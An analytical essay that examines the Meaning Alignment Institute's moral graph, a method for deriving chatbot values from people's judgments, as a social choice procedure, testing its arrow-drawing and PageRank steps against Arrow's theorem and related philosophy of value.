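# The Moral Graph as a Social Choice Procedure

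## How a moral graph is made from people's judgments

A moral graph records which values a group of people consider wiser than which others, and in what kind of situation. Its nodes are short written descriptions of values. An arrow from one node to another means that participants broadly agreed that somebody who used to choose by the first value and now chooses by the second has become wiser, at least in the context attached to the arrow. The Meaning Alignment Institute, a research organisation, devised the graph to guide the training of AI chatbots. A chatbot would answer by the values that rank highest in the context at hand, instead of applying one short list of principles everywhere.

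Edelman and Klingefjord published the design in *Introducing Democratic Fine-Tuning* in August 2023, after winning a grant from OpenAI. Two months later, *OpenAI x DFT* (Edelman and Klingefjord, 2023) reported a first trial with 500 Americans. The fullest account is *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024), which calls the procedure Moral Graph Elicitation. An appendix to that paper suggests that information about how values fit together may get past some impasses of social choice theory, the study of how to turn many people's judgments into one result. This would matter well beyond chatbots, but the paper doesn't develop the suggestion. Testing it requires some of that theory and a close look at the procedure.

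### Profiles, aggregation rules and a majority cycle

Social choice theorists call the full set of individual judgments a profile. An aggregation rule is a method, specified before the judgments come in, that turns every possible profile into a collective ranking, graph or choice.

Majority rule is the most familiar example. It takes two options at a time and puts one above the other if more people rank them that way than the opposite way. With only two options this works well. With three it can break down, as an invented case shows. Three parents rank three values by how wise each would be as a guide to raising a child:

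| | Wisest | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| First parent | Family harmony | Curiosity | Discipline |
| Second parent | Curiosity | Discipline | Family harmony |
| Third parent | Discipline | Family harmony | Curiosity |

The first two parents put curiosity above discipline, so curiosity beats discipline by two to one. The first and third put family harmony above curiosity, so family harmony beats curiosity by the same margin. But the second and third put discipline above family harmony. These majorities form a cycle, although each parent's ranking is consistent. Whichever value a chatbot adopted, two of the three parents would think the same other value wiser. Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, from 1951, shows that the problem extends far beyond majority rule. With three or more options, no rule for combining rankings can satisfy all of a short list of seemingly modest conditions.

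Klingefjord and colleagues say they do not want an aggregative mechanism. They think voting on values would discard the contexts in which people hold them and stop people's moral learning at the average. Their model is Wikipedia or Stack Overflow, where a large group works on one shared structure and ends up approving of it. Even so, someone has to count answers before adding an arrow to the graph, and an algorithm then picks winners from the arrows. This is an aggregation rule in the broad sense, and it can fairly be examined like any other. It differs in its profile, which consists of participants' answers to a handful of questions about whether an imaginary person became wiser, rather than their rankings of the options.

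### From interview to values card

The procedure starts from scenarios, which are questions a user might ask a chatbot that have no obvious right answer. The 2023 trial had three. In one, a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what she should do. In another, a parent whose ten-year-old refuses to do his homework and spends all his time at the computer asks how to make him behave. In the third, a user asks what weapons the January 6th rioters used. Each participant picked a scenario and told an interviewing chatbot, running on OpenAI's GPT-4, what ChatGPT should consider in its reply.

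People tend to answer that kind of question with a rule or a slogan. The interview is meant to find out what they pay attention to when they make such choices themselves. The chatbot can ask about similar choices they have made, the good that a rule protects, episodes from their lives, or somebody they admire. It then uses their replies to draft a values card with a title, a one-line summary and a list of things to attend to.

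The list is the main part of the card, and it includes only considerations that a person might want to honour for their own sake. Klingefjord and colleagues give the example of choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a dear friend. Whether the place allows the intimacy one values in a friendship could go on the card, but whether it is open could not, because that matters only as a means. In the trial, 97% of participants got as far as a card.

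The interview does not always preserve a participant's view. In a transcript that Klingefjord and colleagues print, a participant first writes that the girl should do what Jesus would want and that abortion is murder. After questions about a pregnancy scare in college and about reading the Bible, the chatbot offers a card titled "Religious Adherence", which directs ChatGPT to help users adhere to their religious beliefs. The participant accepts it for Christians only, because encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist in their faith would violate her own. The chatbot replies that the card reflects her personal values and will not guide interactions with all users. This reply is hard to reconcile with the purpose of the exercise, which Edelman and Klingefjord describe as producing one model that works for everyone. She repeats her restriction and the chatbot thanks her for submitting her value, but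 the transcript shows no revised card, so the card that went forward was broader than the value she held.

Before showing participants a card, the system checks for duplicates by looking for earlier cards close to it in an embedding space, a numerical representation that places texts of similar meaning near each other. A language model then decides whether any of these earlier cards expresses the same value. Two cards match only if people following either one would attend to exactly the same things, each card fully captures what the other's contributor cares about, both have the same level of detail, and both contributors would regard any remaining difference as an oversight. (The August 2023 design by Edelman and Klingefjord had a looser test, which treated two cards as identical if they would lead to the same choices in the same situation.) If the system finds a match, the participant sees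 the earlier card and says how well it fits. If not, the new card joins the pool. Afterwards, 95% of participants said that the card they ended up with represented them well.

In an ordinary election, the candidates are set before voting begins. Here, participants add the options during the process, and a language model decides which entries count as the same value. Merging too many entries erases distinctions people might have disagreed about, while merging too few splits judgments that belong together across near-duplicates. When two people hold the same value, the graph keeps the wording of whoever submitted it first.

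### Stories and wisdom judgments

To find out how the values relate, GPT-4 first groups cards when one could plausibly be a wiser version of another. For a pair within a group, it then works out what both values were really about, what a person might come to understand about the first, and how each item on the first card looks from the standpoint of the second. It uses this to write a short first-person story about someone who moved from the first value to the second.

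The institute's most-used example comes from the parenting scenario. The card "Inspiring Discipline" lists examples of discipline, role models, strategies for instilling it and the sense of achievement from disciplined action. "Igniting Curiosity" lists moments when a person's eyes light up, signs of genuine curiosity and chances to guide somebody towards their passions. The context is "when motivation is an issue". GPT-4 proposed that both values aim at achievement and personal growth, and that curiosity can drive these more powerfully than discipline alone. In the resulting story, the narrator keeps to routines but feels exhausted and uninspired, then talks with a friend about astronomy and ends up researching it for hours without any need for force.

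Participants read the story alongside the two cards and say whether the narrator became wiser, meaning that the new value clarifies what mattered in the old one or balances it with other concerns. They broadly agreed that curiosity does this for discipline, and the arrow from discipline to curiosity went into the graph. They found no such relation between igniting curiosity and fostering a healthy family environment. A person who moved from one to the other would have come to care about something else, which Klingefjord and colleagues call a shift in focus.

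The procedure borrows from deliberative democracy the practice of reading an argument before voting, which has an obvious drawback. The astronomy story ends happily, but one could as easily write about a gifted dabbler who never finishes anything until she learns some discipline, and participants might have found that story just as convincing. Klingefjord and colleagues accept that the model can bias this step and that nobody yet knows how far a persuasive story can sway people. They suggest that real changes of mind, drawn from users' conversations, could one day replace the invented ones. For now, the language model has a good deal of control over the agenda, because two values can't be linked by an arrow unless it writes a story about them.

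Each participant judges three stories. The system picks the three stories whose themes are closest to the participant's own card, so people judge stories related to what they already care about.

### When an arrow goes into the graph

According to the October 2023 report by Edelman and Klingefjord, participants could give four answers about a story: the move was an increase in wisdom, it was a decrease, the two values were unrelated or parallel concerns, or they were unsure. An arrow needed most voters to see an increase. Even then, Edelman and Klingefjord dropped it if a substantial minority thought it ran the opposite way or if the answers were too scattered.

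Their measure of scatter is entropy. If *p*ᵢ is the share of participants who gave answer *i*, then

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

The result is 0 bits when everybody gives the same answer. With four possible answers it reaches its maximum of 2 bits when each of them gets a quarter of the votes. Three invented splits show how the two filters work together:

| Wiser | Less wise | Unrelated | Unsure | Entropy |
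|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5% | 10% | 5% | about 1.0 bit |
| 40% | 10% | 25% | 25% | about 1.9 bits |
| 70% | 25% | 3% | 2% | about 1.1 bits |

For the top row, the four terms of the sum are roughly 0.26, 0.22, 0.33 and 0.22. The total is low because most people gave the same answer. Few of the others thought the person became less wise. In the middle row, the answers are spread almost as evenly as possible, and the entropy filter would presumably remove it. The bottom row's entropy is almost as low as the top row's, yet a quarter of the participants think the person became *less* wise. Entropy measures only how concentrated the answers are, not which answers people gave, so a separate check for opposing minorities is needed.

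Edelman and Klingefjord give no numerical cut-off for a "substantial" minority or for "high" entropy, and refer readers to the project's code for details. They also say there are three checks but describe only two; the third may be a minimum number of voters, which they mention elsewhere. The cut-offs matter because they are part of the aggregation rule. The same answers would produce a dense graph under lenient cut-offs and a nearly empty one under strict cut-offs. The October report adds another restriction, that no arrow may close a loop.

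In the 2024 account, Klingefjord and colleagues instead list three possible answers (yes, no and not sure) and say that an arrow appears when a majority agrees that one value is wiser than the other. They do not mention entropy. With only three answers, a "no" could come from somebody who thinks the narrator went backwards or from somebody who thinks the two values are unrelated, and the filter against opposing minorities depends on telling these people apart.

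The August design left open how to choose a value for the chatbot from the graph once the arrows are in place. Edelman and Klingefjord thought that counting only the values people had endorsed directly would be safest for democratic legitimacy, but they also saw a case for following the arrows further. Suppose Alice judges Betty's value wiser than her own, and Betty judges Carla's value wiser than her own. Alice has in effect said that Betty is wise about this, so perhaps Alice's vote should pass to Carla's value.

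The 2024 paper applies that idea using PageRank, an algorithm originally for ranking web pages, which scores each node by the scores of the nodes pointing to it. Klingefjord and colleagues run it for each context, and the value with the highest score wins. They compare this to filling a job by asking everyone for the best person they know and then following the referrals, instead of holding a vote among all possible candidates. In a context where the only arrow ran from discipline to curiosity, curiosity would win. In longer chains, the method credits people with judgments they never made. For example, nobody asked Alice about Carla's card, and she might dislike it if she read it.

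### The size of the 2023 trial

The 500 participants, recruited through the platform Prolific, were representative of the United States by age, sex and political affiliation. Half finished within 15 minutes. Klingefjord and colleagues counted 85 distinct values and 100 edges across the three scenarios.

The graph is sparse. Eighty-five values form 85 × 84 / 2 = 3,570 pairs, so 100 edges link fewer than 3% of them. Some of these pairs combine values from different scenarios, such as talking about abortion and describing a riot, and nobody would expect an edge between them. If the values were divided evenly among the scenarios, there would be about 1,160 pairs within scenarios, and 100 edges would link at most 9% of those.

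Each edge also rested on few judgments. Five hundred people judged three stories each, which gives 1,500 answers. If every answer had gone to a pair that ended up with an edge, the average edge would have 15 answers behind it. Some answers went to pairs that failed, so the true average must be lower. Even 15 answers can mislead, because if the public were evenly divided between yes and no on a story, 15 randomly chosen people would still give ten or more yeses about 15% of the time.

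A missing arrow between two values is hard to interpret. Participants may have disagreed about the pair or seen no relation between the values. Too few of them may have judged the pair, or GPT-4 may never have written a story connecting the two values. In a textbook preference profile, every voter ranks every option, but in a moral graph missing comparisons are normal.

The October 2023 figures are inconsistent with those from 2024. In 2023, Edelman and Klingefjord counted 71 potential edges with enough votes to consider and eliminated 2 because participants disputed their direction. In 2024, Klingefjord and colleagues reported 100 edges and said they left out unresolvable conflicts about 4% of the time. Seventy-one candidates cannot yield 100 edges, so the counting method must have changed, but neither account explains how.

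Klingefjord and colleagues showed participants their own value next to one that others had judged wiser and one that others had judged less wise, and 89% agreed that their value's position was fair. But they were judging a diagram and had not used a chatbot trained on it. Edelman and Klingefjord expected satisfaction to fall once moral graphs had consequences that some people disliked.

### After the trial

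The plan in October 2023 was to expand from 3 scenarios to 100, with participants from around the world, and then train a version of ChatGPT on the larger graph. In the follow-up grant proposal *Wise AI*, Klingefjord instead planned to generate synthetic data based on the same theories of moral learning and train an open model on it. A main risk he named was that a moral graph might have to be bigger than expected before it improved on existing methods. An undated project list from the Meaning Alignment Institute shows a "large-scale synthetic moral graph" as funded and in progress, and a proposed moral graph on San Francisco housing policy as still seeking funding.

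The Meaning Alignment Institute released *WiseLLama-8B*, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 retrained on synthetic conversations that centre on values. Work of this kind can show whether values cards are a good format for teaching a model, but it can show little about collective choice, because to the extent that a language model supplies the judgments, there are no human opinions to aggregate. *Choice Vectors* (Watson et al., 2025) also proposes a "moral graph" method, but as part of a system for fitting a model to one person's values, so it does not need to reconcile the values of many people.

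In *Full-Stack Alignment* (December 2025), Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues place the moral graph in a wider family they call thick models of value, which are structured representations that build in some account of what a value is. They describe this family as "still mostly theoretical", with few existing implementations, and use the 2023 trial as their case study of moral graphs. Their open questions include whether the method can scale to larger and more diverse populations, and what formal properties can be established for democratic ways of aggregating values.

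## What it means to call one value wiser than another

The arrows in a moral graph represent judgments that one value is wiser than another. Under Definition 2.3 of Klingefjord and colleagues, a person considers value *a* wiser than value *b* in context *c* if, after learning to choose by *a*, that person no longer needs to choose by *b* in *c*. In their examples, this can happen because *a* clarifies *b* or balances it with other concerns.

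A wiser value replaces the less wise one. For example, a parent who has learned to base choices on curiosity no longer has to look for ways to instill discipline.

The definition concerns what someone thinks after learning to choose by the new value, which participants who read the astronomy story hadn't necessarily done. They had to estimate from a short fictional story whether someone who had learned this would still need discipline. Klingefjord and colleagues designed the stories to suggest this kind of replacement, but they concede that participants may have meant something else by "wiser".

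### Taylor on gains, Chang on balance

The idea of clarification comes from the philosopher Charles Taylor's *Explanation and Practical Reason*. Taylor thinks reason can settle a moral dispute by examining the move from one position to the other, even without criteria that both sides accept and that prove one of them right. The move is a gain in understanding if somebody can tell a convincing story of it as an advance, and nobody can tell a similarly plausible story of the reverse move.

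Taylor's main example comes from physics. Aristotelians held that nothing moves without a mover, so they struggled to explain why a cannonball keeps flying after it leaves the barrel. Once later physicists treated continued motion as needing no explanation, they could make sense of both the cannonball's flight and the Aristotelians' long trouble with it. Taylor sees a moral parallel in the decline of gruesome public executions. People in the eighteenth century already thought pain was bad, but they also thought that a terrible crime upset a cosmic order, which only a terrible punishment could restore. As belief in that order declined, people had less reason to override their concern about pain. A gain of this kind can involve dropping part of the old outlook altogether, since people who no longer believe in the cosmic order don't try to restore it.

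The idea of balance comes from Ruth Chang's *All Things Considered* (2004), which asks how people weigh very different considerations against each other. In one of her cases, a philosophy department has one graduate place left and two candidates. Alyssa is original but somewhat unclear, and Bertrand is slightly clearer but not very original. Chang holds that the department can rank them because originality and clarity are both parts of a more comprehensive value, philosophical promise, which determines how much each counts in the circumstances. Many comprehensive values have no name. Some considerations have no comprehensive value in common, such as Chang's examples of the usefulness of a corkscrew, the beauty of an equation and the taste of sea urchin sushi. One could invent a formula for weighing these, but a person who used other weights wouldn't be making a mistake.

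Chang's theory is about comparing applicants, policies or meals, and it does not imply that a comprehensive value makes its parts unnecessary. A department looking for philosophical promise still has to look for originality. Perhaps Klingefjord and colleagues only mean that nobody needs to consult the old value *separately*. But a values card is a list of things to attend to, and a chatbot that follows the card has only that list, so a card that balances curiosity with discipline has to mention discipline somewhere. Definition 2.3 thus combines Chang's comprehensive values, which keep the old value as a part, with Taylor's gains, which may discard some of it.

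### Whether the relation runs one way

The relation "wiser than" is asymmetric if *x* being wiser than *y* rules out *y* being wiser than *x*. Taylor builds asymmetry into his account, but the condition about need does not guarantee it. Someone comforting an upset friend might learn to choose by close listening or by patience, and find that either one makes the other unnecessary. If need were the only condition, each would be wiser than the other. Clarification or balance has to determine which value is wiser, but Klingefjord and colleagues offer these as examples, not requirements.

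Taylor's standard calls for trying the story in reverse as well. A participant who reads about the move from discipline to curiosity can object to it without hearing the best case for the opposite move. A story about a gifted dabbler who learns discipline might convince the same people. If both stories convinced them, neither move would be a gain by Taylor's standard, and the graph should have no arrow between the two values.

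### Chains of replacement

A relation is transitive if, whenever B is wiser than A and C is wiser than B, C is also wiser than A. Passing Alice's vote along to Carla's value makes sense only if wisdom works like this. An invented case shows how it can fail. The context is "when a patient has had bad news":

| Value | What a doctor attends to |
|---|---|
| A: Telling everything | Every finding, however grim; every question the patient asks |
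| B: Telling at the right pace | Findings that bear on the patient's choices; signs of how much the patient can take in today |
| C: Keeping company | Signs of how much the patient can take in today; fears the patient has not voiced |

One doctor moves from A to B when she realises that she told patients everything so they could make their own choices, and that hearing every finding on the first day doesn't help them do that. She no longer needs A. Another doctor moves from B to C when he sees that he paced the news to keep patients from feeling overwhelmed and alone, and that staying with them does more for this than any schedule. He no longer needs B. But a doctor who went straight from A to C would sometimes still need A, because C doesn't cover the facts a patient must know to choose between an operation and palliative care.

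The chain fails because people decide again at each step what mattered. If K(A) is what mattered in A and K(B) is what mattered in B, then moving from A to B requires B to cover K(A), and moving from B to C requires C to cover K(B). C is certain to cover K(A) only if K(A) is part of K(B). Here it isn't, because the second doctor didn't think the facts that patients need were the point of B, even though B covers them.

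One could reply that the second doctor made a mistake, and that a wiser value should keep everything worth keeping in the old one. Under that stricter definition, a single consistent person's judgments would be transitive, because anything worth keeping in A would survive in B and then in C. But this argument requires the same standard of what is worth keeping at every step from A to C. Klingefjord and colleagues want to do without such a standard, and describe moral learning as a series of locally justified moves with no ultimate grounding or universal rule. This makes the method acceptable to people who disagree about foundations, but it also removes the most obvious reason to expect transitivity.

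The trial made such losses easy to miss. Different participants could judge different arrows in a chain, and GPT-4 built each story around something the two values shared, which drew attention to what the second value kept from the first.

### What the 89% agreed to

Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that they assume some transitivity. They think it seems to hold for at least one "step", citing the 89% of participants who found their own value's position fair. Each of these participants saw their own card, O, between a less wise card, L, and a wiser one, W. Someone who thinks O is in the right place has agreed, at most, that O is wiser than L and that W is wiser than O. Transitivity concerns whether W is then wiser than L, which the survey question didn't cover. A participant could find O's position fair and still deny that W can replace L.

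A better test would ask people who had accepted both arrows to read a story about somebody moving directly from L to W and say whether that person became wiser. They would also judge some stories about pairs that no chain connects, because people may say yes to almost any well-told story. The trial could have included the main part of this test, since each participant judged three stories, enough for the three sides of one triangle.

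In an appendix, Klingefjord and colleagues describe the 89% differently. They report asking people with a "less wise" value whether they endorsed the winning value ahead of their own, and say that people did so 89% of the time. That would be much better evidence, because a winning value can be several arrows away from a participant's card, so endorsing it could mean accepting a comparison that followed only from the chain of arrows. But the appendix refers back to the section with the fairness question, where participants saw neighbouring cards and judged the position of their own. That section describes more fully what participants saw, and it supports only the weaker claim.

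The participant who submitted "Religious Adherence" shows why the wording matters. Under her card, ChatGPT would attend to, among other things, the consequences of not adhering to one's religious beliefs. Under the winning card in that branch of the graph, "Faith-anchored personal growth", it would consider a person's own relationship with their faith and the importance of conscience. A believer might accept that most Americans would rank the winner higher, and call the result fair, while thinking that it leaves out what she cared about most. Klingefjord and colleagues also use the supposed endorsements to argue that people could check the moral reasoning of a superintelligent AI, but agreement about a card's position is weak support for that claim.

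### Pairs without an arrow

A relation is complete if it ranks every pair, counting ties as rankings. The "wiser than" relation is incomplete because it did not rank igniting curiosity against fostering a healthy family environment. Klingefjord and colleagues explain that there is no obvious balancing value people can use to decide when each applies.

This doesn't look like a tie. If the two were equally wise, a small improvement to the curiosity card should make it the wiser one, but no extra line about curiosity would remove the need for a healthy family. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* calls two things incomparable when no positive comparison between them, such as "better than", is true. Wlodek Rabinowicz's *Value Relations* (2008) examines another possibility, which Chang proposed and called parity, in which two things are comparable although neither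 is better and they aren't equally good. Chang's theory also gives a reason to keep looking for a balancing value. Parents choose between an evening with the telescope and a family dinner, and a comprehensive value that nobody has named may guide them. A card for that value would sit above the other two but wouldn't put an arrow between them, because a good parent needs both.

Many pairs should therefore have no arrow even if everyone judged every pair perfectly. Other pairs lack an arrow because nobody judged them or because people disagreed. Where people disagreed, Klingefjord and colleagues would leave the choice to the model's discretion.

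A chatbot should treat these gaps differently. It can use incomparable values side by side without going against anybody's judgment. With a contested pair, some participants will think it has favoured the less wise value whichever one it chooses, so "discretion" means overruling them. If nobody has judged a pair, people should be asked. The finished graph looks the same in all three cases, so telling them apart requires keeping the answers behind every missing arrow. Even those answers would not be enough under the three-answer version of the question, where a "no" is ambiguous.

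### Judgments and preferences

Social choice theory usually starts from preferences, but judging one value wiser than another is different from preferring it. Rabinowicz (2011), in *Democracy*, points out that someone can consider one option better overall and still prefer another, perhaps because the other is better for them. For example, a tired parent may judge curiosity wiser than discipline and still want a chatbot that gets the homework done tonight.

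Unlike a preference, a wisdom judgment can be mistaken. A participant may have missed something that was lost between one card and the next, or have heard only one of two equally plausible stories. It is harder to say what would make such a judgment correct without an ultimate grounding. One option is to appeal to what people would think under ideal conditions. Adler (2016), in *Aggregating moral preferences*, examines theories of this type, in which moral facts consist of the preferences of idealised advisors. If the advisors still disagree, the theory needs its own aggregation rule, and Adler uses the framework of Arrow's theorem to investigate what the moral facts would then be.

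The difference between judgments and preferences also affects the case for the Pareto condition, which requires the collective ranking to put *x* above *y* if everyone does. With preferences, the condition is easy to justify, because choosing *y* over *x* would give everyone something they want less. Many theorists also accept a stronger version, which requires the group to put *x* above *y* if some people do and everyone else is indifferent. Choosing *x* then pleases some people and frustrates nobody.

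Rabinowicz accepts the stronger version for preferences but rejects it for value judgments. Suppose 10 people out of 100 judge *x* better than *y* and the other 90 judge them equally good. The 90 people's judgment should count as much as anyone else's. He makes this precise by choosing the collective ranking with the smallest average distance from the individual rankings. Let *k* be the distance between "*x* is better" and "they are equal". If the group adopts "*x* is better", the distance is 0 for 10 people and *k* for 90, so the average is 0.9*k*. If it adopts "they are equal", the average is 0.1*k*. The tie has the smaller average however one measures distance. A moral graph that requires a majority for an arrow would also not rank *x* above *y*, because only 10 of the 100 people would vote for that arrow.

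Rabinowicz allows an exception when the group only has to pick one best option. All 100 people then agree that *x* is among the best, but only 90 think so of *y*, so the group should pick *x*. Choosing a single value for a chatbot looks like this kind of task, but the exception would rarely apply. A participant who calls two values unrelated has not said that they are equally wise, and so has not agreed that either is among the best.

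Rabinowicz keeps the weaker version, which requires everyone to agree, for judgments as well as preferences, but for a different reason. A group that departs from a shared judgment ignores good evidence, though even good evidence can mislead. It doesn't deny anyone what they want, as it would if it departed from a shared preference. Rabinowicz mentions, but sets aside, the problem of spurious unanimity, where people agree only because their differences cancel out. Suppose everyone judges frankness wiser than reassurance with anxious patients. Half of them think frankness calms patients, and want patients calm, while the other half think it alarms patients, and want them alarmed enough to act. Whichever half is wrong about the effect would change its mind on learning the truth.

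Spurious unanimity is a problem for preferences too, but a group that follows unanimous preferences has at least given people what they asked for. Moral graphs also have a more ordinary source of false agreement, since the same language model writes the stories that participants read. If a story obscures the drawbacks of moving from one value to another, everyone who reads it may make the same mistake. For wisdom judgments, the Pareto condition is best treated as a strong presumption, which evidence of a shared error can overturn.

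## Which of Arrow's conditions the moral graph gives up

Arrow's theorem is the best known of the impasses that Klingefjord and colleagues hope to get past. A moral graph can do this only if it violates one of the theorem's conditions or falls outside its framework.

### Five conditions that no rule can satisfy

Arrow considered a finite group of two or more people who each rank the same options. Their rankings may contain ties but must be complete and transitive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* lists five conditions on a rule for combining them:

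- Universal domain: the rule gives a result for every possible profile, however much people disagree.
- Ordering: the result is always a complete and transitive ranking.
- Weak Pareto: if everyone puts *x* above *y*, so does the collective ranking.
- Independence: the collective ranking of *x* and *y* depends only on how individuals rank those two against each other.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no person whose strict rankings always become the group's, whatever everyone else thinks.

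Arrow proved that with three or more options, no rule satisfies all five conditions. Majority rule fails only the ordering condition, as the three parents' cycle illustrated.

The Borda count avoids cycles by awarding points. With four options, a voter's first choice gets four points, the second three, and so on. This always produces a ranking, but it violates independence, as an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows. Of 15 voters, eight rank the options *z*, *x*, *y*, *w*, six rank them *x*, *z*, *w*, *y*, and one ranks them *y*, *x*, *z*, *w*. Option *z* wins with 52 points to 51 for *x*. If the lone voter switches to *x*, *y*, *w*, *z*, then *x* wins by 52 points to 51, even though that voter still ranks *x* above *z* and nobody else has changed their ranking.

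Arrow's theorem applies as much to conflicting value rankings that a group wants to reconcile as it does to preferences, so asking people which value is wiser, instead of which they prefer, does not avoid it.

### Why the conditions conflict

Endriss and Grandi (2016), in *Graph Aggregation*, prove the theorem by asking which groups of people can determine the collective ranking. Assume there are no ties, which keeps the argument short. Say that a group wins on *x* over *y* if the collective ranking puts *x* above *y* whenever exactly the members of that group do. Independence guarantees that the collective ranking of *x* and *y* depends only on who ranks *x* above *y*. The Pareto condition implies that the whole population wins on every pair and the empty group wins on none.

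Suppose a group G wins on *x* over *y*, and let *z* be any third option. Suppose also that the members of G rank the options *x*, *y*, *z*, while everyone else ranks them *y*, *z*, *x*. The collective ranking puts *x* above *y* because G wins on that pair, and *y* above *z* because everyone does. By transitivity, it puts *x* above *z*. Only the members of G rank *x* above *z*, so G wins on that pair too. If the members of G instead rank the options *z*, *x*, *y*, the same reasoning shows that G wins on *z* over *y*. Repeating these steps covers every pair, so a group that wins on one pair wins on all of them.

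Now take two winning groups, G and H, and this profile:

| People | Highest | Second | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| In both G and H | *x* | *y* | *z* |
| In G only | *z* | *x* | *y* |
| In H only | *y* | *z* | *x* |
| In neither | *z* | *y* | *x* |

Exactly the members of G put *x* above *y*, and exactly the members of H put *y* above *z*. Because G and H are both winning groups, the collective ranking must put *x* above *y* and *y* above *z*, and therefore *x* above *z*. Only people in both groups put *x* above *z*, so the overlap of G and H is also a winning group. The top three rows have the same pattern as the three parents' rankings.

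The last step uses completeness. If one group puts *x* above *y* and everyone else puts *y* above *x*, a complete ranking without ties must match one side or the other. So for any group, either the group wins or the people outside it do. The whole population wins, so if we divide it into two parts, one of them must win. We can then divide the winning part again. If one half doesn't win, everyone outside that half does. The other half is the overlap between those people and the part we divided, so it wins. Repeating the division therefore leaves a single person who wins.

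That person is a dictator. Any larger group containing them also wins. If it didn't, the people outside it would win, and so would the overlap between those people and the dictator. But that overlap is empty, and an empty group can't win. So the dictator gets their way regardless of who agrees with them.

### Rankings that nobody submitted

Arrow's theorem does not apply directly to the 2023 trial because it takes rankings as input, and participants never gave any. Each participant judged three stories, which covers less than 0.1% of the 3,570 possible pairs of values. Even among the values for a single scenario, three pairs would be less than 1% of the possible pairs.

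To see what the procedure would do with full information, suppose that every participant judged every pair of values in one context, and that each person's answers formed a ranking. This assumption favors the procedure because it removes the gaps and the small samples. It is artificial, since a sensible person may consider two values unrelated. But allowing partial judgments as well wouldn't avoid Arrow's theorem, because a rule that accepts them must still handle the profiles in which everyone has a complete ranking, and the conditions already conflict there.

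The trial also violated independence in a way that this idealisation leaves out. The system matched stories to each participant's card, so a participant who held the same opinion about discipline and curiosity but submitted a different card might have seen different stories. The graph might then have lacked the vote needed to include the arrow between discipline and curiosity. Assigning stories at random would remove this dependence.

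### Drawing the arrows and picking a winner

The 2024 rule for drawing arrows behaves like majority rule when its input is full rankings. It produces a graph for every profile and includes every arrow that all participants support. Only the votes on a pair affect the arrow between those two values, and no participant can impose an arrow on everyone else. But the resulting graph need not be a ranking, because it can contain a loop, as it would for the three parents.

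The stricter filters of 2023 can replace loops with gaps. One parent in three opposes each arrow in the parents' loop, and if that counts as a substantial minority, none of the arrows goes in. Filters can also break a chain where there is no loop. Suppose that 100 participants rank three values as follows:

| Participants | Wisest | Second | Least wise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | C | B | A |
| 20 | B | A | C |
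| 20 | A | C | B |

Eighty people judge B wiser than A, and 80 judge C wiser than B, but only 60 judge C wiser than A. If the filter rejects any arrow that more than 30 people oppose, the graph has arrows from A to B and from B to C but none from A to C.

Klingefjord and colleagues determined the graph's winning value by ignoring the arrows of the one small cycle they found and then running PageRank. PageRank gives every value a score, so the resulting ranking is always complete and transitive, possibly with ties. This meets the ordering condition, but the procedure no longer satisfies independence.

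In the parents' example, all three arrows between their values belong to the loop, so deleting it leaves the values tied. Suppose the third parent decides that curiosity is wiser than family harmony and changes nothing else. Curiosity then beats both other values, so there is no loop to delete and the arrow from discipline to curiosity stays in the graph. Curiosity now ranks above discipline instead of tying with it, although no parent has changed their mind about those two. The October 2023 rule that no arrow may close a loop creates the same kind of dependence, because whether an arrow can be added depends on which others are already there. PageRank violates independence even on graphs without loops, since a value's score depends on arrows elsewhere in the graph.

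Deleting loops can also violate the Pareto condition. Suppose we add a fourth value, obedience, which all three parents rank directly below discipline. Majorities put obedience above family harmony, family harmony above curiosity, and curiosity above discipline, so the arrow between obedience and discipline is part of a loop. Every other arrow among the four values also belongs to a loop, so deleting the loops leaves no arrows. PageRank then gives discipline and obedience the same score, even though every parent considers discipline wiser.

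| Condition | Majority arrows | Loops deleted, then PageRank |
|---|---|---|
| Universal domain | Kept | Kept |
| Ordering | Given up | Kept |
| Weak Pareto | Kept | Given up |
| Independence | Kept | Given up |
| Non-dictatorship | Kept | Kept |

Like ordinary voting rules, the moral graph avoids Arrow's theorem by violating one of its conditions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, almost all familiar voting methods in which people rank three or more options violate independence. Reasons might supply the richer information that Amartya Sen thought social choice needed, but that is a separate question. Once participants have voted, the procedure draws arrows and runs PageRank without using the cards' content.

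### Leaving some pairs unranked

One could use the graph itself, without running PageRank. Majority arrows fail only the ordering condition, and part of that condition, completeness, looks wrong for values anyway. Nobody should have to rank igniting curiosity against fostering a healthy family environment. Maynard-Zhang and Lehmann, in *Representing and Aggregating Conflicting Beliefs* (2003), similarly argue that a group's ordering shouldn't have to be complete, because individuals will almost certainly disagree about some pairs.

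Dropping completeness while keeping transitivity gains very little. Endriss and Grandi study rules that combine many people's graphs into one, where everyone draws arrows between the same nodes. A rule must include any arrow that everyone draws and leave out any arrow that nobody draws. It must also satisfy independence, which means that whether an arrow appears depends only on who draws it. They ask which properties the collective graph is guaranteed to have when every individual graph has them.

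Their answer depends on how a property links arrows to each other. A property is *contagious* if, throughout the graph, accepting one arrow forces us to accept a neighbouring one, given suitable arrows elsewhere. It is *implicative* if two arrows can force a third, and *disjunctive* if in some situations at least one of two arrows must be present. The full definitions also require that other combinations of the arrows remain possible. Transitivity is contagious and implicative, and completeness is disjunctive.

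Endriss and Grandi prove that, for graphs with at least three nodes, any rule that always preserves a property that is both contagious and implicative must be an oligarchy, meaning that an arrow appears exactly when everyone in a fixed group accepts it. If the property is also disjunctive, the group shrinks to one person, a dictator. Arrow's theorem follows as a special case. The first two steps of the proof sketched above use only transitivity, but the proof needs completeness to keep dividing the winning group.

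Weymark (1984), in *Arrow's theorem with social quasi-orderings*, had already found the same pattern for rankings that may leave some pairs unranked. If all members of the ruling group strictly prefer one option to another, society ranks it strictly higher. If two members have opposite strict preferences, society leaves the pair unranked. Treating unranked pairs as ties doesn't help much, because Allan Gibbard proved in 1969 that an oligarchy remains even if the collective ranking is complete and only its strict part has to be transitive.

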